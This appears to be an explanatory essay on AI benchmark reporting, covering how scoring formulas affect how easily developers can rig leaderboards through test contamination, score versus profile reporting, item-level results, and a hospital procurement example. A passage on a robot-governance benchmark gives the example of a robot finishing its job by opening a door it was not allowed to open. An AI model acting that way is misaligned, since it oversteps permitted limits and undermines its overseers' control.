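How much contamination matters to a ranking depends on the formula. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, took each model on a leaderboard in turn and calculated the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on to put it in first place. They assumed that training on a test gives the model full marks there and changes nothing else. The typical (median) model needed this many:

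| Formula | MMLU (57 subjects) | BBH (24 reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Suppose a model scores 60% in all 57 subjects and the leader averages 70%. The model is 570 points behind in total and gains 40 points for each subject rigged to give it full marks, so its developer has to rig 15 subjects to overtake the leader. Now suppose 22 models are ranked by mean win rate instead, and in every subject the leader beats 20 of its rivals, including our model, which beats ten. Full marks now count only as first place, so rigging a subject gives the model 11 more wins and takes one from the leader. The model starts 570 wins behind and gains 12 on the leader with each rigged subject, so its developer has to rig 48.

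A company with a mediocre model is less likely to rig a leaderboard because its model is too far behind the leader. It is therefore more useful to count the models that could come first by rigging five tests or fewer than to focus on the typical model. On MMLU, the percentages that Gordienko and colleagues report correspond to three of the 22 models when ranked by average score and one when ranked by mean win rate. Both counts include the existing leader, so no challenger could have taken first place under the mean win rate by rigging five tests or fewer. On BBH, which had 4,507 models, the counts were about 44 and 22. The mean win rate was still safer, but over twenty models could have come first.

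The researchers also prove that finding the smallest set of tests to rig under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since they found the exact answer on both leaderboards with ordinary optimisation software.

The study's assumptions favour developers who cheat, because in practice leaked questions often raise a score only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other things. Even so, the study gives evaluators a reason to prefer win rates, though they have to weigh it against the known drawbacks of win rates. A buyer with agreed trade-off rates still has little reason to use win rates, and might do better to ask for tests that developers haven't seen.

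### Whether a profile is harder to game

A profile makes gaming harder in some ways. The model with 15 rigged subjects has an average of 70.5%, which looks like a legitimate narrow win, but its profile shows 100% in those subjects and 60% in the other 42, which would look suspicious. To avoid that pattern, a developer would have to aim for less than full marks and rig more subjects to reach the same average. Readers of a profile also weight results differently, so a developer can't satisfy all of them by improving only the one or two results that most affect an index.

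Each result in a profile is easier to rig than an index that combines them. Suppose leaked test material raises a model's result on one test by 20 points. An equally weighted index of ten tests rises by only two points, but a buyer who looks only at that test is misled by the full 20. A profile also gives developers more chances to claim first place. If five equally good developers compete on ten unrelated tests, each has about an 89% chance of coming first on at least one by luck, and can then advertise that result.

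Publishing the components beside the score seems better than publishing either alone. Developers can still optimize for the score, but readers can check the components for odd patterns. The components also show developers where they could gain points easily, though for public tests they could learn this by running the tests themselves. Keeping the questions private probably matters more than the choice between a score and a profile, because a leaked test can make both unreliable.

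### Four ways to report results

Publishing only the score is the least useful option, because readers can't change the weights, apply a hard limit or find out why one system beat another. The score alone may still be enough for a rough judgement about progress over several years.

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both publish more detail behind their scores, but buyers can't use it in the same way. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average, so a buyer can recalculate the score with other weights. Epoch's index comes from fitted curves, so giving one test more weight isn't a matter of simple arithmetic. Epoch also publishes separate indices for particular fields, which partly make up for this if one of them matches what the buyer needs.

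A third design gives a separate grade for each area and no total. This suits readers whose priorities differ widely or who require a minimum in one area. Using letters instead of numbers adds a distortion, though, because one more point raises a developer's grade only if it crosses a boundary, such as the one between C and B.

The most detailed design gives each system's result on every test item. Burnell and his co-authors recommend publishing these results so that other people can make their own breakdowns, and they also recommend breaking results down by features that might affect performance. In one of their examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at breast cancer screening, but it missed some cancers that all six had found. Neither a single score nor an ordinary profile would have shown that the system and the radiologists could usefully check each other.

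The hospital would also need the results for each patient if it bought C and had doctors look for danger signs as well. Out of 100 high-risk cases, C misses 20, and doctors who catch 85% miss 15. If they miss different patients, together they miss nobody. If C also misses everyone the doctors miss, together they miss 15, and C adds nothing to safety. The profile is the same in both cases, so the hospital can't use it to work out which one applies.

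Researchers rarely publish results in this detail. Burnell cites a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results, though HELM has published item results for a variety of models. Detailed results are also easy to misread. Someone who compares two equally good systems on 20 groups of items, using the usual 5% significance level, will on average find one significant difference by chance. Burnell therefore advises analysts to choose the important features in advance where possible and to correct for the number of comparisons.

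Burnell's guidelines also recommend providing information about each item, including the correct answers. That helps honest analysts, but it would also help a developer who wants to train on the test. An evaluator could publish which items each system passed, with a description of each item such as "long document, two drugs with similar names", and keep the questions private until it retires the test. Until then, outsiders would have to trust the descriptions.

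### Safety ratings with and without a total

Some evaluators refuse on principle to give one number for safety. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose a test of whether people can keep control of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. It has seven parts:

- whether the system uses only the abilities it is allowed to use;
- whether it still follows its rules when conditions get worse, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable;
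- whether it recovers safely from failures;
- whether its rules still work in a new place or on a different robot;
- whether it stays safe after a software upgrade;
- how quickly a person can step in;
- whether it keeps a full record of what happened and who authorised it.

They say these qualities can't be reduced to a single safety scale or inferred from task success. A robot may finish its job by opening a door it wasn't allowed to open, and a well-controlled robot may fail a job because it stopped to ask. They also don't want to treat all failures as equivalent.

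These are good reasons to measure the seven parts separately and keep them apart from task success, but they don't rule out a total. An index can give unequal failures unequal weights, and its value can jump when a system crosses a hard limit. Qin and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale with recovery. Their suggested measures include how often the system contains a failure locally, makes an unsafe attempt to recover, or breaks a rule while recovering. Anyone who wants a single result for recovery has to decide how many successful recoveries make up for one unsafe attempt.

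The Future of Life Institute gives each company an overall grade in its AI Safety Index, alongside grades for separate areas. An overall grade is easier for the public to remember and for journalists to report, so it puts more pressure on a company. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, that pressure can also do harm, because if a company can raise its grade by publishing more policies, writing them may take time away from safeguards that outsiders can't see.

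The Institute's index and *EmbodiedGovBench* also serve different readers. Someone asking which companies take safety more seriously may need only a rough ranking. Someone approving a robot for a hospital ward needs to know whether a nurse can stop it in time, and a good record of its past actions won't make up for a slow stop. A publisher serving both readers could give an overall grade only to systems that meet every stated minimum. For any other system, it would report which minimum the system failed instead of a respectable average.

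### What an adequate report contains

A report should let a reader recalculate the score, change it to suit another purpose and judge how far to trust the order. For the hospital's comparison, it could look like this:

| Part of the report | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing one system to draft discharge summaries; the score is not meant for deciding what doctors should check |
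| Components | Accuracy, danger-flagging and cost for A, B, C and D, with a definition of each measure |
| Normalisation | All measures converted to dollars per 1,000 summaries |
| Weights and their origin | $3 for a point of accuracy and $2 for a point of danger-flagging, with the names of the people who set them and the questions they answered |
| Hard limits | None; a minimum of 85% for danger-flagging would exclude C |
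| Uncertainty | 500 summaries and 200 high-risk cases per system; B leads C by $3, with a 95% interval from −$13 to $19 |
| Rankings under other weights | C overtakes B if a point of danger-flagging is worth less than $1.82 |
| Version | The exact version of each system, the dates of the tests and prices, and the version of the formula |

The report should explain in more detail where the weights came from if the people who set them have something to gain. A doctor who advises the maker of B might honestly think that a missed danger should count for more than the hospital has assumed, but readers should know about the connection. The report should also state whether the hospital set the weights before it saw the results.

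If a public ranking uses win rates or average ranks, the publisher should list every model compared, because Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model can reverse the order of two others. For any public ranking, the publisher should also state how many versions each company tested, including any it withdrew, and whether developers could have seen the questions. It should give the same details for people who took the test, including any attempts that were replaced, since replacing a few poor first attempts with later ones can change whether people or machines score higher.

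The purpose is harder to state for a public index, because the publisher doesn't know who will use it. A stated purpose of "general capability" gives a buyer little help. The publisher could instead describe the buyer its weights would suit, such as a software company that cares equally about coding and office work and doesn't mind the price. A hospital would then know to change the weights before using the ranking.

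If the maker of B updates its system after the hospital signs a contract, the 97% for danger-flagging was measured on a version the hospital no longer uses. The contract could require the maker to announce updates in advance, so that the hospital has time to repeat the test. The hospital can reuse the same high-risk cases if it has kept them private.
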